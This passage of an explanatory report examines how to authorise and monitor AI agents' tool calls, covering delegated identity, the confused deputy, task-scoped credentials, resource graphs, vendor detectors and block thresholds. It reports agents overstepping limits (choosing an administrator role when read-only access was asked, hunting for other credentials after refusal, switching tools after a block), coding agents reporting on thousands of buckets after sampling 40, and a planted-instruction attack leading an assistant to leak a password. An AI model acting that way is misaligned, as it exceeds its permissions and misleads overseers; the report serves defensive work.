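Suppose that in run D, an employee who isn't allowed to see the sales figures asks the document assistant for a report comparing last quarter's plan with actual sales. His request is worded the same as the one in run A, so a policy written from the request allows every step, and the run contains no outside file that might trigger a detector. The two runs differ only in who is asking. The firm already keeps a record of who may see what, but a control can use it only if the call includes the employee's identity.

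### Whose identity is behind a call

A cloud service checks the caller's permissions before carrying out a call. When the caller is a program, the service checks the permissions of its workload identity, the account or role the program runs under. The firm can give the assistant access to the sales database in several ways, and each leaves a different trace.

When several programs share a service account, it needs enough permissions for all of them. The log records only the account, so an investigator can't tell whether the assistant or a nightly backup read sales-db. Google Cloud now offers each agent its own identity. By default, other programs don't share it, and developers can't create long-lived keys for it.

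If the assistant has its own role, the log records the assistant but not the employee. Microsoft recommends this arrangement for work that doesn't involve a user, such as scheduled tasks and monitoring. If the assistant takes requests from the whole firm, runs A and D look the same in the log.

Under delegated authority, a user signs in and consents, and the agent receives a token that lets it act for that user within limits. In Microsoft's example, an agent that schedules meetings for Alice can manage only her calendar. Run D would fail under this arrangement because the employee's token doesn't give access to the sales database. Delegation also makes the log more informative. Google Cloud records both identities when an agent acts for a person. Microsoft's delegated tokens identify the user and the agent's blueprint, the template from which a firm creates its agents.

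Coding agents on a developer's machine often use the developer's login. AWS notes that this login may have administrator rights, which the developer received on the assumption that a person would decide when to use them. The developer's name appears in the log whether she or the agent ran the command.

| Access through | What limits the agent | Who appears in the log |
|---|---|---|
| A shared service account | The combined permissions of every program on the account | The account |
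| The agent's own role | The role's permissions | The agent |
| A user's delegated authority | What the user consented to, within her own access | The user and the agent |
| A user's own login | Everything the user can do | The user |

None of these log entries records the reason for the call, and delegation can mislead an investigator. In run B, the log would show that the employee read a database password through the assistant, although she had only asked for a summary.

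### Authority that comes with the environment

Ambient authority is the access that a program has because of where it runs, without anyone having to grant it. If an environment variable contains a key to the secret store, the tool that reads secrets can use the key, but so can a shell command that the agent runs to count the lines in a file.

An agent may also have authority beyond its own environment. Goel describes a development agent that works in a restricted container but can start the company's build and deployment pipeline. The pipeline runs with production credentials, and its logs may contain tokens that the agent can read. A list of the agent's own permissions would therefore understate what it can do.

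Goel tested how a small agent used such authority in four situations, with ten runs before and ten after adding a defence to each. He counted a run as unsafe if the agent went beyond its task, for example by reading a secret or sending it out.

| Situation | Defence | Unsafe runs | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent has a shell but needs only file tools | A shorter list of tools | 40% → 0% | 70% → 60% |
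| A repository contains planted instructions | A filter on content | 90% → 50% | 100% → 100% |
| Environment variables contain secrets | Removing the secrets | 100% → 0% | 100% → 100% |
| A pipeline script sends secrets out | A policy check | 100% → 0% | 100% → 100% |

The filter had to recognise hostile text, and half the runs were still unsafe with it. It also added nearly 54 minutes of running time, mostly because the agent kept retrying. Removing the secrets from the environment did not require judging any text and added 23 seconds.

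These results favour limiting what an agent can reach over trying to recognise bad instructions, but they come from one model and four artificial tasks. Zero unsafe runs in ten is compatible with a true rate of up to about 26%, at 95% confidence. A more serious limitation is that the agent could finish its task without the secrets Goel removed, whereas the document assistant needs the database password to write its sales report.

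### The confused deputy

In run D the assistant is a confused deputy. The term comes from Hardy's 1988 paper *The Confused Deputy*, which tells a "nearly true story" about Tymshare, a company that sold time on its computers. Customers could run a compiler and name a file for its debugging output. The compiler also collected usage statistics in a file in its own directory, so Tymshare had given it permission to write to files there. The same directory held the billing records. One customer named the billing file as the destination for the debugging output, and the compiler overwrote the records.

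The compiler's code had been correct until Tymshare gave it the extra permission. It then had both the customer's authority and its own licence to write in the directory, with no way to specify which one to use for a particular file. Checking file names wouldn't have solved this, because the directory contained other sensitive files and some people had good reasons to write there. Tymshare added a command that let a program choose between its two authorities, but some applications soon needed more than two.

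Hardy preferred capabilities, which are references that both identify a file and authorise their holder to use it. The customer would give the compiler a capability for the output file instead of the file's name, and a customer without access to the billing file would have no capability for it to pass on.

`read_secret` has the same flaw as the compiler. Its argument is a name that any employee or document can supply, while the permission comes from the assistant's role. For an agent, the condition for a confused deputy is:

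```
r ∉ P(user)   and   r ∈ P(agent)   and   the agent acts for the user
```

Here `r` is a resource and `P(x)` is the set of resources that `x` may use. In run D, `r` is the sales database. The condition includes the last part because the assistant may have work of its own, such as a nightly check of all the databases, and no user's permissions are relevant to that.

### From twelve secrets to one

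The remedy is to let the agent use a permission only when its user also has it. Suppose the assistant's role can read 12 secrets because every department uses the assistant. The employee in run A is entitled to the data that three of them unlock, and her report needs one.

```
role                   12 secrets
role ∩ user             3 secrets   sales-db, archive-db, stock-db
role ∩ user ∩ task      1 secret    sales-db
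```

The symbol ∩ means the intersection, the items that all the sets have in common. Here, the intersection is the assistant's effective permissions for this request. Ordinary code can now refuse 11 of the 12 possible reads without judging anyone's intentions, nine of them based on the employee's entitlements alone. This removes most of the ambiguous cases if we count secrets, but the gain may be smaller if we count calls, because employees mostly ask for data they are entitled to.

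The control has to compute the intersection of the assistant's permissions and the user's at the moment of the call. The assistant may serve a sales manager and then a trainee a minute later, so a set of permissions fixed in advance would have to cover both. It would also go out of date when people change jobs or lose access.

The table shows the result for the call to read sales-db, assuming the employees in runs B and C have the same entitlements as the employee in run A.

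| | Run A | Run B | Run C | Run D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The role may read sales-db | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The user is entitled to the sales data | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| The task needs sales-db | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Decision from the role alone | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |
| Decision from role and user | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed | Refused |
| Decision from role, user and task | Allowed | Refused | Refused | Refused |

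Run B passes the check on role and user because a planted instruction has no identity of its own. The assistant is acting for an employee who is allowed to see the sales data, and the supplier who wrote the instruction doesn't appear in any permission record. The task does rule out the call, since summarising a document requires no secrets, but an identity system doesn't record what the task needs. That information has to come from a contextual policy, which may be wrong or too broad.

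An attacker can also get past the task check by hiding the instruction in a document for a task that uses the data they want. If the instruction is in the plan that an employee uploads for a sales report, sales-db belongs to all three sets and the assistant is allowed to read it. Only the later email to an outside address reveals the attack.

The intersection is also harder to compute than it looks in the example. Employees who may see the sales figures don't usually have permission to read the database's password, so a literal comparison of permissions would find no overlap. The firm has to record which data each secret gives access to. Alternatively, the assistant could query the database under the employee's delegated authority, without the shared password. In one of Google Cloud's arrangements, a gateway between the agent and its tools decrypts the user's credential, so the agent never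 holds it. Run B's attacker would then have no password to steal, although a hijacked assistant could still fetch the sales figures and email them.

### Credentials for a single task

A firm can enforce the smaller set by giving the assistant a temporary credential that opens nothing else. In the method that AWS describes, the application asks for temporary credentials for a role and attaches a session policy, an extra set of rules for that session. The session policy can only take permissions away. For run A it could look like this:

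```json
{
  "Version": "2012-10-17",
  "Statement": [{
    "Effect": "Allow",
    "Action": "secretsmanager:GetSecretValue",
    "Resource": "arn:aws:secretsmanager:eu-west-1:111122223333:secret:sales-db-??????"
  }]
}
```

The question marks stand for random characters that the secret store adds to each name. If the assistant tries to read any other secret with this credential, the cloud denies the request, regardless of the model's input or reasoning. The role still covers all 12 secrets, so the firm doesn't need a separate role for every task.

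AWS recommends a session policy for each tool, but the assistant needs a policy that also depends on the task. A single policy for `read_secret` would have to allow access to every secret the tool might ever read. AWS's sample code attaches a general read-only policy, which would be the same for every task.

The request for the credential should also come from code that the model can't change, running in an environment whose credentials the model can't use. If the model can run code in the application's environment, a planted instruction could lead it to request the role again without the session policy.

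These credentials are short-lived as well as narrow. Those in the AWS sample expire after an hour. Google Cloud issues each agent a certificate valid for 24 hours and ties access tokens to it, so a thief can't use a copied token elsewhere. Expiry limits how long a leaked credential remains useful, but it does little about a hijacked run such as run B, which needs only seconds.

Some firms also check each request as it arrives, which is called request-time authorisation. A gateway between the agent and the resource checks which agent is calling, for whom, and whether that person has access. SC Media explains the approach with help from Saviynt, which sells such gateways. In its example, an agent asked to find one salesperson's prospective deals retrieves everybody's and then filters them. The goal is legitimate and the answer may be correct, but the agent has read far more than the task required.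 Saviynt also recommends "zero standing privileges", meaning that the agent receives permissions just before each task and has none between tasks.

Looking up the agent, user and resource gives definite answers. Saviynt's gateway also considers the agent's purpose, which is as uncertain to judge as any other question of intent. SC Media's article contains no test results.

### How the large clouds treat agents' calls

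The three largest cloud providers have all started to distinguish agents from people and ordinary programs, though in different ways.

AWS adds a label to calls that pass through the tool servers it runs itself. A firm can refer to the label in its permission rules, for example to let a developer delete stored files while denying the same action to an agent that uses her login:

```json
{
  "Effect": "Deny",
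  "Action": ["s3:DeleteObject", "s3:DeleteBucket"],
  "Resource": "*",
  "Condition": { "Bool": { "aws:ViaAWSMCPService": "true" } }
}
```

The label also appears in the audit log, next to the developer's role. But these calls count as data events, and AWS says a firm must turn on logging to capture such events.

The label depends on the route a call takes, not on who makes it. If the agent opens a shell and deletes the file with an ordinary command, the request goes straight to the storage service without a label, and the rule above doesn't apply. AWS acknowledges this and advises firms to limit the underlying role or remove the agent's access to a shell. Firms that run their own tool servers have to add a similar label themselves.

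Some firms that were early users used an older set of permissions, made for the tool servers, to block agents. The rules have since changed and those permissions "no longer have any effect", so agents that were once blocked may now have access.

AWS announced IAM for Agents at its re:Invent conference in 2026. The service gives every agent and sub-agent a verifiable identity, according to ITPro's *Trust and security top of mind* (2026). inside-it.ch's *AWS will KI-Agenten von der Leine lassen* adds that agents would use this identity instead of, for example, an employee's permissions. That could close the gap with the shell, provided the agent can no longer reach the employee's login.

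Google Cloud's *Control MCP use with Identity and Access Management* explains that a caller to one of Google's own tool servers needs permission to use tools and permission for the underlying resource. Administrators can allow or deny calls by service or tool name, and can deny any tool not marked read-only. These rules don't cover other companies' tool servers. A rule based on the read-only mark also wouldn't separate the assistant's runs, because `read_secret` changes nothing.

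Microsoft limits the roles and permissions an administrator can give an agent. An agent can't become a Global Administrator or receive permission to change every user account, even with an administrator's consent. Microsoft writes that agents can hold only "lower privileged roles", but its list of permitted roles includes Exchange Administrator and SharePoint Administrator, which control a company's email and shared documents. A permitted role is therefore not necessarily harmless.

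Microsoft's logs don't identify agents consistently. Microsoft describes an audit log field that identifies agents, but a May 2026 copy of its FAQ tells administrators that the audit log doesn't distinguish them by default. The field may be newer than that copy. According to the FAQ, another log, which covers requests for company data such as mail and files, records agents as ordinary applications or users. Investigators have to match it with the sign-in records to find out which were agents.

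Such labels and restrictions let a firm apply stricter rules to agents than to people, but even a perfect label would be the same in all four of the assistant's runs.

### Asked for read-only access

An agent that manages permissions can also choose broader access than the user requested. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a case inside the company in which someone asked Claude to set up read-only access to billing information, and Claude chose a cloud role with full administrative control over the account. Auto mode, Anthropic's permission control for the agent, detected the mismatch between the request and the role before the change took effect.

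Anthropic doesn't report which identity Claude was using or whether the cloud would have blocked the action. If that identity was allowed to assign the administrator role, checking its permissions would not have revealed a problem. Only comparing the action with the request revealed it, as in run C.

If an agent can assign roles to itself or to an account it controls, it effectively has every permission those roles grant, even if its own list of permissions looks short. Microsoft addresses this risk in its directory of users and applications by barring agents from controlling role assignments. In AWS, a security team can attach a permission boundary to a role to limit what the role's other policies can grant. AWS recommends this for roles that agents use, in case someone grants a role too many permissions.

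### Why teams grant broad permissions

Narrow permissions work well for tasks that someone foresaw. If an employee asks the assistant to explain a fall in sales, it may find halfway through that it needs the stock database. She is entitled to that data, but the credential for her task covers only sales-db, so the assistant has to stop or ask for more access. Goel's shorter tool list had a small drawback of this kind, with one fewer task completed in ten runs. Hardy had the same trouble at Tymshare, where every added restriction on opening files broke some legitimate program. The last version of the rules he wrote down had 14 "ands" and "ors".

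A broad role avoids these interruptions and often already exists. AWS observes that developers commonly let agents use the developer's own administrator login or a role made for another application. Permissions also accumulate, because teams add some whenever an agent gets a new tool and rarely remove the old ones. An agent that started with read-only access can end up able to delete data in several services.

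Developers treat permission rules on their own machines in much the same way as AWS describes. Anthropic reported that in June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that lets some shell commands run without a prompt. About 5% allowed every command, and another 43% allowed a whole interpreter such as Python, which in practice can do almost anything. Anthropic published these figures to argue for replacing the prompts with auto mode.

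AWS advises firms to start with restrictive rules and relax them as they learn what their agents need. This is sensible if someone is available to deal with the actions the rules block. Otherwise, an employee trying to finish a report will ask for access to everything, and whoever manages the permissions has little reason to object until something goes wrong.

Refusals can also lead to the behaviour that the permissions should prevent. In run C and the PocketOS case, agents that lacked the right credentials looked for others. A narrow credential therefore protects little if a broader one is available in the same environment. The firm has to remove the old keys from files and environment variables when it introduces the new credentials, and this will break some forgotten scripts that still use them.

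## What do the surrounding cloud resources add?

Checking the role, the user and the task can limit the document assistant's access to a single secret, sales-db, but these checks don't show what the password opens. A permission rule looks the same whether the password opens a practice database or gives administrator access to every database the firm has. To tell these cases apart, a control needs facts about the surrounding resources: what the secret unlocks, how sensitive that data is, whether the application is open to the internet, and who owns the place the data goes next.

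Sysdig, a security vendor, regards reading a credential for a test environment as noise but reading the key that administers production as an incident, according to Help Net Security's *Sysdig AI Defense puts runtime guardrails on AI agents*.

### An inventory held as a graph

A cloud provider can list a firm's machines, roles, secrets and databases, but the connections between them are mostly implicit. Security products therefore collect the lists and store them as a graph, in which each resource is a node and each relationship is an edge.

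Goldberg, Engelberg and colleagues (2026) describe in *Coding Agents Aren't Enough!* how their employer, Sola Security, builds a graph of cloud resources. Software converts data from each provider's API into tables with a common format, then turns the entries into nodes for identities, workloads, data stores and network endpoints. The edges record, for example, which identity can take on which role and which machine can connect to which database. Some edges come from fixed rules and some from matching identifiers in different systems. A language model proposes others, which the software accepts only after checking them against the data. The nodes also include details such as whether a database belongs to production and how critical its contents are.

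For the document assistant, the relevant path would be:

```
outside document → assistant → assistant's role → sales-db → database login → data
```

Engineers call the damage that could spread from one resource or action its blast radius. *SoK* (2025), a survey of trust and authorisation in AI agents, reports one definition as all the resources a subject can access in a permission graph. This measure is useful for reviewing a role, but it doesn't change when the assistant makes a call. If the role is allowed to read sales-db, the path to the data exists before the assistant does anything. To score a call, the software has to start from the credentials the run already holds and work out what that call would add.

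It also has to weigh the resources, because ten test machines may matter less than one payroll database. *Can AI Remediate Backend Failures Safely?* (2026) does this for automatic repairs to failing services. It takes every service within a set number of steps of the repair, multiplies its share of traffic by the estimated chance that the repair will degrade it, and adds up the results. A similar score for reading a secret could be:

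```
score(call) = sum of w(r) × p(r)
              over every resource r within reach after the call but not before
```

Here `w(r)` is the sensitivity of the resource, from 0 to 1, and `p(r)` is the chance that the new credential gives access to it.

### The same call with two passwords

Suppose sales-db opens a test copy of the sales database, with real totals but invented customers. Then suppose it instead opens the production database server as an administrator, because nobody created a login with fewer permissions. The tool, argument, role and audit event are the same in both cases. The sensitivities and chances in the table are invented.

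| Resource newly within reach | Sensitivity × chance | Test login | Production administrator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test copy of sales data | 0.1 × 1 | 0.1 | – |
| Production sales figures | 0.5 × 1 | – | 0.5 |
| Customer records | 0.9 × 1 | – | 0.9 |
| Payroll | 1.0 × 1 | – | 1.0 |
| Backups | 0.8 × 0.5 | – | 0.4 |
| **Score** | | **0.1** | **2.8** |

With the administrator's login, the call scores 28 times as high. The score measures how much harm a hostile call could do, and it is the same for the routine report in run A and the hijacked summary in run B. A control that blocked every call scoring above 1 would stop both. The score is more useful before any run, for spotting that a sales report needs only one of the four production resources. A read-only login to the sales figures would lower the score to 0.5.

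*Bounded Agents* (2026) turns such ratings into a budget. Each resource has a rating between 0 and 1, and each agent has a ceiling. The software adds up the ratings of the resources an agent has used and blocks any resource that would push the total over the ceiling. An agent that delegates work can't pass on more than it has left. With a ceiling of 0.5, the assistant could read a test login rated 0.1 but never an administrator's login rated 0.9, whether or not the request was honest.

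Exposure to the internet affects how likely an attack is. If only employees can use the assistant and it opens only internal files, an outsider has few ways to plant an instruction. If it is a public chatbot, anyone can try to plant one. Sola's product multiplies a resource's exposure by its importance to the organisation, so resources that are both easy to attack and valuable score highest.

The password's destination best distinguishes the runs. If the graph records which database each password belongs to, ordinary code can check whether the assistant sends it there. In run A the password goes to the sales database, in run B to an outside address, and in run C to the archive. Run D, in which an employee requests figures they aren't entitled to, would pass this check because the password goes to the database it belongs to.

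### How much a prebuilt graph helps

Goldberg and colleagues tested Sola's graph against Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex on 28 questions about a real company's AWS accounts. The two coding agents had read-only credentials and AWS's command-line tool, and had to work out the connections themselves. Nobody had a complete list of right answers, so a language model split the three systems' answers into separate factual claims, pooled them and weighted each by its importance for security. Coverage is the share of this weighted pool that a system's answer contained, with partial credit for claims that named resources inaccurately.

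| Questions | Sola | Claude Code | Codex |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 28 | 0.549 | 0.340 | 0.281 |
| Blast radius (4 questions) | 0.600 | 0.278 | 0.288 |
| Secrets and keys (4 questions) | 0.528 | 0.425 | 0.290 |
| Secrets within reach of a compromised workload (1 question) | 0.49 | 0.48 | 0.49 |
| Secrets with more than one reader (1 question) | 0.43 | 0.58 | 0.26 |

Sola's lead was largest where an answer required tracing connections across the whole cloud environment. It had no lead on which secrets a compromised workload exposes, the question closest to the document assistant's case. Goldberg and colleagues explain that their graph had no ready-made links from workloads to the secrets those workloads can read. A firm that buys a resource graph to judge calls to its secret store should check that the graph includes those links.

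The coding agents tended to check only a sample of resources but report on all of them. Claude Code sampled 40 of roughly 5,000 storage buckets and stated that no bucket policies existed. But 65 buckets had a policy granting read access to anyone, though other settings might still have blocked that access. The sample size appeared only in a separate field below the answer. A control that relied on a search like this to classify a destination could misclassify a public bucket as private.

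These results come from a vendor testing its own product, and the pool excludes anything all three systems missed. The test also covers investigation, not live detection. Sola's system took an average of 194 seconds per question, far too long to delay a tool call, although looking up a single stored edge should be much faster. Goldberg and colleagues cite one independent result that supports the same conclusion, in which a model wrote security patches for Kubernetes, a system that runs software in containers. When the model received a description of how the running parts were connected, the share of correct patches rose from 11.1% to 78.0% for problems that depended on those connections and didn't change for the others.

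### One attack in three layers

The graph describes possible events, and a firm has to connect it to live records of the model's inputs, the processes on the machine and activity in the cloud to find out which of them are occurring.

Wiz, another security vendor, describes a customer chatbot with a flaw that lets an attacker bypass its login. The attacker sends a manipulative prompt, and the chatbot runs code to fetch sensitive data. The model's log shows an ordinary exchange, the chatbot is meant to fetch data, and the cloud records valid access. The attack becomes visible when someone considers the chatbot's public address, login flaw and tools together with the sensitivity of the data.

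Wiz's *AI Runtime Threat Detection* traces a similar attack in which the attacker tells a publicly accessible agent to download and run a script.

| Layer | What Wiz detects | A possible innocent reading |
|---|---|---|
| Model | A suspicious prompt that leads to running code | A user wants help with an installation |
| Processes | A script that looks for credentials and tries to open a reverse shell, which gives someone elsewhere a command line on the machine | The search could be part of a setup, but the shell is hard to explain |
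| Cloud | A request asking which identity the credentials belong to, a database export to outside storage, and lookups of known malicious domains | Many tools check their identity, and a partner may need the export, but the domains are hard to explain |

Wiz connects these events by linking the process on the machine to the role it uses in the cloud. This works well when one application has one role and there is little activity. If two employees ask the document assistant for a sales report at the same moment, the audit log shows two identical reads by the same role, and an analyst can't tell from the role which read belongs to which conversation. The software by Zheng and colleagues, which links an agent's model traffic to system events, looks for actions within 100 to 500 milliseconds of a model's response and compares their arguments. It could still mismatch two simultaneous reads of sales-db.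 A session identifier in every log would solve this.

A delay can also keep a firm from linking an action to the agent that caused it. An agent may write a script to a file that an unrelated program runs an hour later, outside both the time window and the agent's family of processes. *Agent-Warden* (2026) addresses this by tracking the file from the process that wrote it to the one that later reads it. It doesn't interpret the agent's intent, so a firm would still need the model's log to do that.

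Wiz's runtime example is also easier to detect than run B, because a reverse shell and a known malicious domain would each justify an alert without correlation. Run B uses only approved tools, so the process records would add very little.

### Google's detectors for hosted agents

Google Cloud's *Agent Platform Threat Detection overview* lists detectors for two of these layers, separate from Google's anomaly detection for whole sessions. One group monitors processes while a hosted agent runs and flags actions such as a search for private keys or an unexpected shell. It also uses a language-processing model to check whether Bash and Python scripts are malicious. The other group reads audit logs and the agent's output. Google labels all of these detectors as previews.

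Some of the severity ratings depend on facts about the target or the caller's authority.

| What the agent does | Default severity |
|---|---|
| Exports a Cloud SQL database to a public or outside bucket | High |
| Copies BigQuery data to a table outside the organisation | High |
| Extracts BigQuery data to a public or outside bucket | Low |
| Looks up its own permissions without authorisation | High |
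| Looks up its own permissions with authorisation | Low |
| Fetches a token for its own account from the metadata server | Low |

An export to the firm's own private bucket would not match the first three descriptions, so whether there is a finding depends on who owns the bucket and whether it is public. The ratings aren't entirely consistent. Google rates an export to an outside bucket High when the data comes from Cloud SQL but Low when it comes from BigQuery, its data warehouse, and gives no reason for the difference.

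None of the detectors listed for hosted agents covers an agent reading a secret it is allowed to read, so run B would probably produce no finding. The process watcher can also take up to a minute to start, so a short run may finish first. The watcher stores nothing if it finds no incident, so an analyst who later learns that a harmless-looking step started an attack would have to reconstruct that step from other logs.

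### Why the logs disagree

Sysdig reports that for each action an agent logs, the operating system's kernel records about seven processes. For example, an agent may log "run the tests" as one action, but the command starts a shell, which starts a test program, which starts several workers. Sysdig calls the figure an "early insight" and gives no sample or method, so it is best treated as a rough indication.

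Loris Degioanni, Sysdig's chief technology officer, argues that a mismatch between what an agent reports and what its actions show is itself a detection. This can't apply to the number of processes, since seven for one logged action is normal by Sysdig's own figure, but it makes more sense for their effects. If the agent logs a test run and one of the seven processes sends a credential file to an unknown server, the number of processes is normal but the effect doesn't match the agent's report.

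Sysdig's figure probably also applies more to coding agents than to the document assistant. A coding agent works through shell commands, which start many processes. The assistant's tools may all run inside one long-lived server program, so the kernel could record one process for hundreds of tool calls. The kernel would record an encrypted connection to the secret store, but not which secret the store returned. The cloud audit log would identify the secret.

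Wiz, Google and Sysdig give no detection or false positive rates with these descriptions, and no independent test of their products has been found. The closest measurement is the test by Goldberg and colleagues, which covers a different vendor's product.

### Where a code push lands

Anthropic has published more about how one of its controls came to use a fact about a destination. The control is Claude Code's classifier, a language model that can block an agent's action before it runs. It checks actions such as pushes, which send code from a developer's machine to a repository on a server.

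At first, the classifier trusted only the repository the agent was working in. The early default rules, which the software developer Simon Willison reproduced on his blog, also blocked pushes straight to a repository's main branch because they bypass review. Neither rule depended on who could read the repository, so an agent working on a public project could copy confidential material into it and push to a repository the classifier trusted.

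Anthropic then hired Apollo Research, an AI safety company, to insert artificial attacks into real coding sessions for two weeks. Apollo shared the attacks that got through, and Anthropic responded mainly by giving the classifier more context, including whether a repository is public, the state of its code, and rules for handling different kinds of data. Apollo tested the new version on attacks that Anthropic hadn't seen. The new version caught about half of those the old version had missed, and missed about 2% of those the old version had caught. Across all the attacks, including those Apollo had shared, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. Anthropic reports only the combined effect of the changes, so the contribution of the destination check is unknown.

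The classifier now checks what a push or a request to merge code contains and whether it goes to a public, private or trusted repository. Confidential material may go into a private repository, but a public one may receive only its own project's work. Being private doesn't by itself make a repository an acceptable place for passwords or personal data.

The check is limited because the classifier often has to infer whether a repository is public. According to Anthropic's *Configure auto mode*, the classifier treats a repository as private unless the server and name suggest otherwise or the conversation contains evidence that it is public. The agent could run a command to look this up, but the classifier wouldn't see the result, because it reads only the user's messages and the agent's commands. Anthropic removed command output so that instructions planted in it couldn't influence the classifier,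 but this also removed the most direct evidence of where the code will end up.

Users can fill such gaps by describing their trusted repositories, buckets and domains in plain language. The classifier ignores descriptions stored in the project's own settings files, because a downloaded repository could otherwise include one that marks it as trusted. If users don't describe what counts as production, the classifier treats any server with "prod" in its name as sensitive. That rule would miss a production server called "atlas" and flag a disposable machine called "prod-copy".

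### What an inventory misses

A stored graph misses any changes made since its last update. Suppose the firm rebuilds its graph every night, and at noon an engineer replaces the test login in sales-db with the administrator's. The secret keeps its name, so until the next rebuild the control scores the call at 0.1 instead of 2.8. Goldberg and colleagues acknowledge that coding agents have an advantage because they read the current state of the cloud. A control could use the graph to find the connections and then check live whether the secret has changed since the last update.

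Resources outside the account are harder to cover. The token in the PocketOS case gave access to a hosting provider across several environments, and a graph of the company's other cloud accounts wouldn't have included that access. In the AWS accounts that Goldberg and colleagues examined, five outside accounts could read storage buckets, and one of them could read 53. A graph can record that permission, but not what the other account's owner does with the data. Goldberg and colleagues expect their product's lead to grow when a company uses several providers, because a coding agent would have to match identities across providers for every question, but they haven't tested this.

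Even an up-to-date graph may contain no information about the outside address in run B. The control can establish that the address doesn't belong to the firm, but neither does the address of the auditor who legitimately receives the sales report.

The address also appears late, because the assistant proposes the email only after reading the password. Much of the cloud evidence in Wiz's example appears even later. By the time the log shows the database export, the data may already be in the attacker's storage.

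## What should a control do when a call deviates?

A control that acts before the evidence is complete will sometimes be wrong. If the document assistant requests access to sales-db after opening an outside file, the firm can record the call and wait, or refuse it and perhaps disrupt a legitimate report. The better choice depends on how likely the call is to do harm and how much damage would result from waiting on a harmful call or refusing a legitimate one.

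### Six possible responses

| Response | If the call was legitimate | If it was hostile |
|---|---|---|
| Log it | Nothing changes | It succeeds, and the log helps with the clean-up |
| Raise an alert | An analyst loses some time | It succeeds unless the analyst is faster |
| Ask a person | The work waits for an answer | It fails only if the person notices the danger |
| Refuse it and let the agent continue | The agent needs another way to finish | It fails, but the agent may try another route |
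| Narrow the agent's credentials | Later steps may fail too | The agent can do less from then on |
| Stop the run | The task ends, perhaps half done | The run ends, but earlier calls stand |

Logs and alerts don't interrupt legitimate work, but they rarely prevent damage when a run is short. In run B, an alert would mostly help the firm identify which password to change.

Asking works only if the question goes to someone who can answer it. The employee in run B knows that she asked for a summary and that a summary needs no password. A security analyst asked the same question doesn't know what she requested. In run D, an employee requests figures he isn't entitled to see, so asking him doesn't help because he will say yes. And if the assistant builds its reports overnight, nobody will answer until morning.

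After a refusal, the agent receives the reason and can try something else. A coding agent often has several ways to do the same thing, but in run A the assistant can't write the report without the password. Letting the agent try another way is a risk when the run is hostile or the agent is overeager, as with the coding agent that switched download tools after Sophos blocked it.

Narrower credentials let part of the work continue. The firm could let the assistant keep reading documents but bar it from secrets and outside email for the rest of the run. If the suspicion was mistaken, the report fails at a later step, where the error may look like a database fault. In run C, a failed login also set off the search for another password.

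Stopping the run is the surest way to prevent further calls, but it can cause damage. If an agent is moving customer records from one database to another, stopping it halfway leaves some records in each.

### Sorting actions into classes

*Autonomous Action Runtime Management (AARM)* (Errico, 2026), a specification published in February, sorts actions into classes and assigns a decision to each. The control can allow an action, deny it, change its arguments, ask a person, or defer it until more information arrives.

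| Class | Starting rule | What the context shows | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forbidden | Always deny | Irrelevant | Deny |
| Context-dependent deny | Allow | The action conflicts with the request | Deny |
| Context-dependent allow | Deny | The action clearly fits the request | Ask a person, or allow |
| Context-dependent defer | Either | Too little, or signals that conflict | Defer |
| Standard allow | Allow | Nothing unusual | Allow |
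| Standard deny | Deny | No sign that the action fits the request | Deny |

For the document assistant, the firm could forbid any call that publishes a password. Reading sales-db would be a standard allow in run A and a context-dependent deny in run B, where the policy permits the read but the request doesn't require it. Errico's example of a context-dependent allow is an agent that deletes database records after its user asks it to clean up her own test data.

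Deferring a call differs from asking a person about it because the control may be able to resolve the doubt itself, for instance by looking up who owns a resource. Under AARM, a control must defer the call when a rule needs a fact the session doesn't yet contain, when two rules of equal rank conflict, or when its confidence falls below a set level. Any later call that needs the result must also wait, while unrelated calls should go ahead. If the doubt isn't resolved in time, the control denies the call by default.

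That default is sensible for reading a secret, but denying a call isn't always safer. Errico describes an agent that starts to replace a credential outside the usual maintenance window. If the firm was replacing a leaked password and the request timed out overnight, the denial would keep the leaked password in use.

Changing the arguments has a different drawback. A control could let a database query run but remove the column with customers' names. The agent would still get an answer and carry on. If it was writing a report that needed those names, the report might be wrong without anyone noticing, whereas a refusal would at least show the agent that something was missing.

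AARM is a specification, and Errico reports no test of how often a control classifies actions correctly. One optional measure is the distance between the embeddings of the original request and the current action, calculated as 1 minus their cosine similarity. A greater distance suggests that the agent has drifted from its task, and Errico leaves each firm to set its own limit. The measure would probably help little with run C, because Zavrak found that changing a single identifier barely moves an embedding.

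### When blocking is worth it

A short calculation gives a firm a starting point for such limits. Let `p` be the probability that a call is harmful, `C` the cost of a wrong block and `L` the loss from a missed attack. Blocking costs something only if the call was legitimate, and allowing it costs something only if it was harmful:

```
expected cost of blocking = (1 − p) × C
expected cost of allowing = p × L

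block when   p × L > (1 − p) × C
that is,     p > C / (C + L)
```

Suppose a wrong block costs $50 in lost time. If a missed attack would cost $50,000, the firm should block any call whose probability of being an attack is above 50/50,050, or about 0.1%, even if it is almost certainly harmless. If the attack would cost only $200, the threshold rises to 50/250, or 20%. The table also includes wrong blocks valued at $1, for one retry by the agent, and $500, for a ruined night's work.

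| Cost of a wrong block | Loss of $200 | Loss of $5,000 | Loss of $50,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 | 0.5% | 0.02% | 0.002% |
| $50 | 20% | 1% | 0.1% |
| $500 | 71% | 9% | 1% |

A single threshold for all calls would therefore be a mistake. A call involving the password to a test database needs a different threshold from one involving the production server's password. Facts about the surrounding resources help the firm estimate `L`. If each refusal disrupts honest work less, the threshold also falls, and the firm can block more calls without doing more harm to that work.

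The same rule applies to a detector's flags. In the earlier estimate for Snowflake, which rests partly on assumed figures, about 36 daily flags were false and 1.6 were real. If each false block cost $50, blocking every flagged run would cost $1,800 a day. It would prevent about $81,000 in daily losses if each bad run cost $50,000, but only about $320 if each cost $200. The firm should block in the first case and log or review the flags in the second.

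The formula needs `p` to be a real probability, and a classifier's stated confidence may not be one. `L` should include only the loss that a block at this point would still prevent, which is much smaller once the password has left the firm.

### How auto mode reads a user's permission

Claude Code's auto mode has more published measurements than the other controls that act on single calls in live products. It replaces most permission prompts with automatic decisions. Tools that only read or search run without a check. Anthropic also lets the agent edit files inside the project, because developers can review those edits through version control. Shell commands, web requests, outside tools and changes to files elsewhere go to a classifier. A separate probe scans what the tools return and adds a warning if the text looks like an attempt to redirect the agent.

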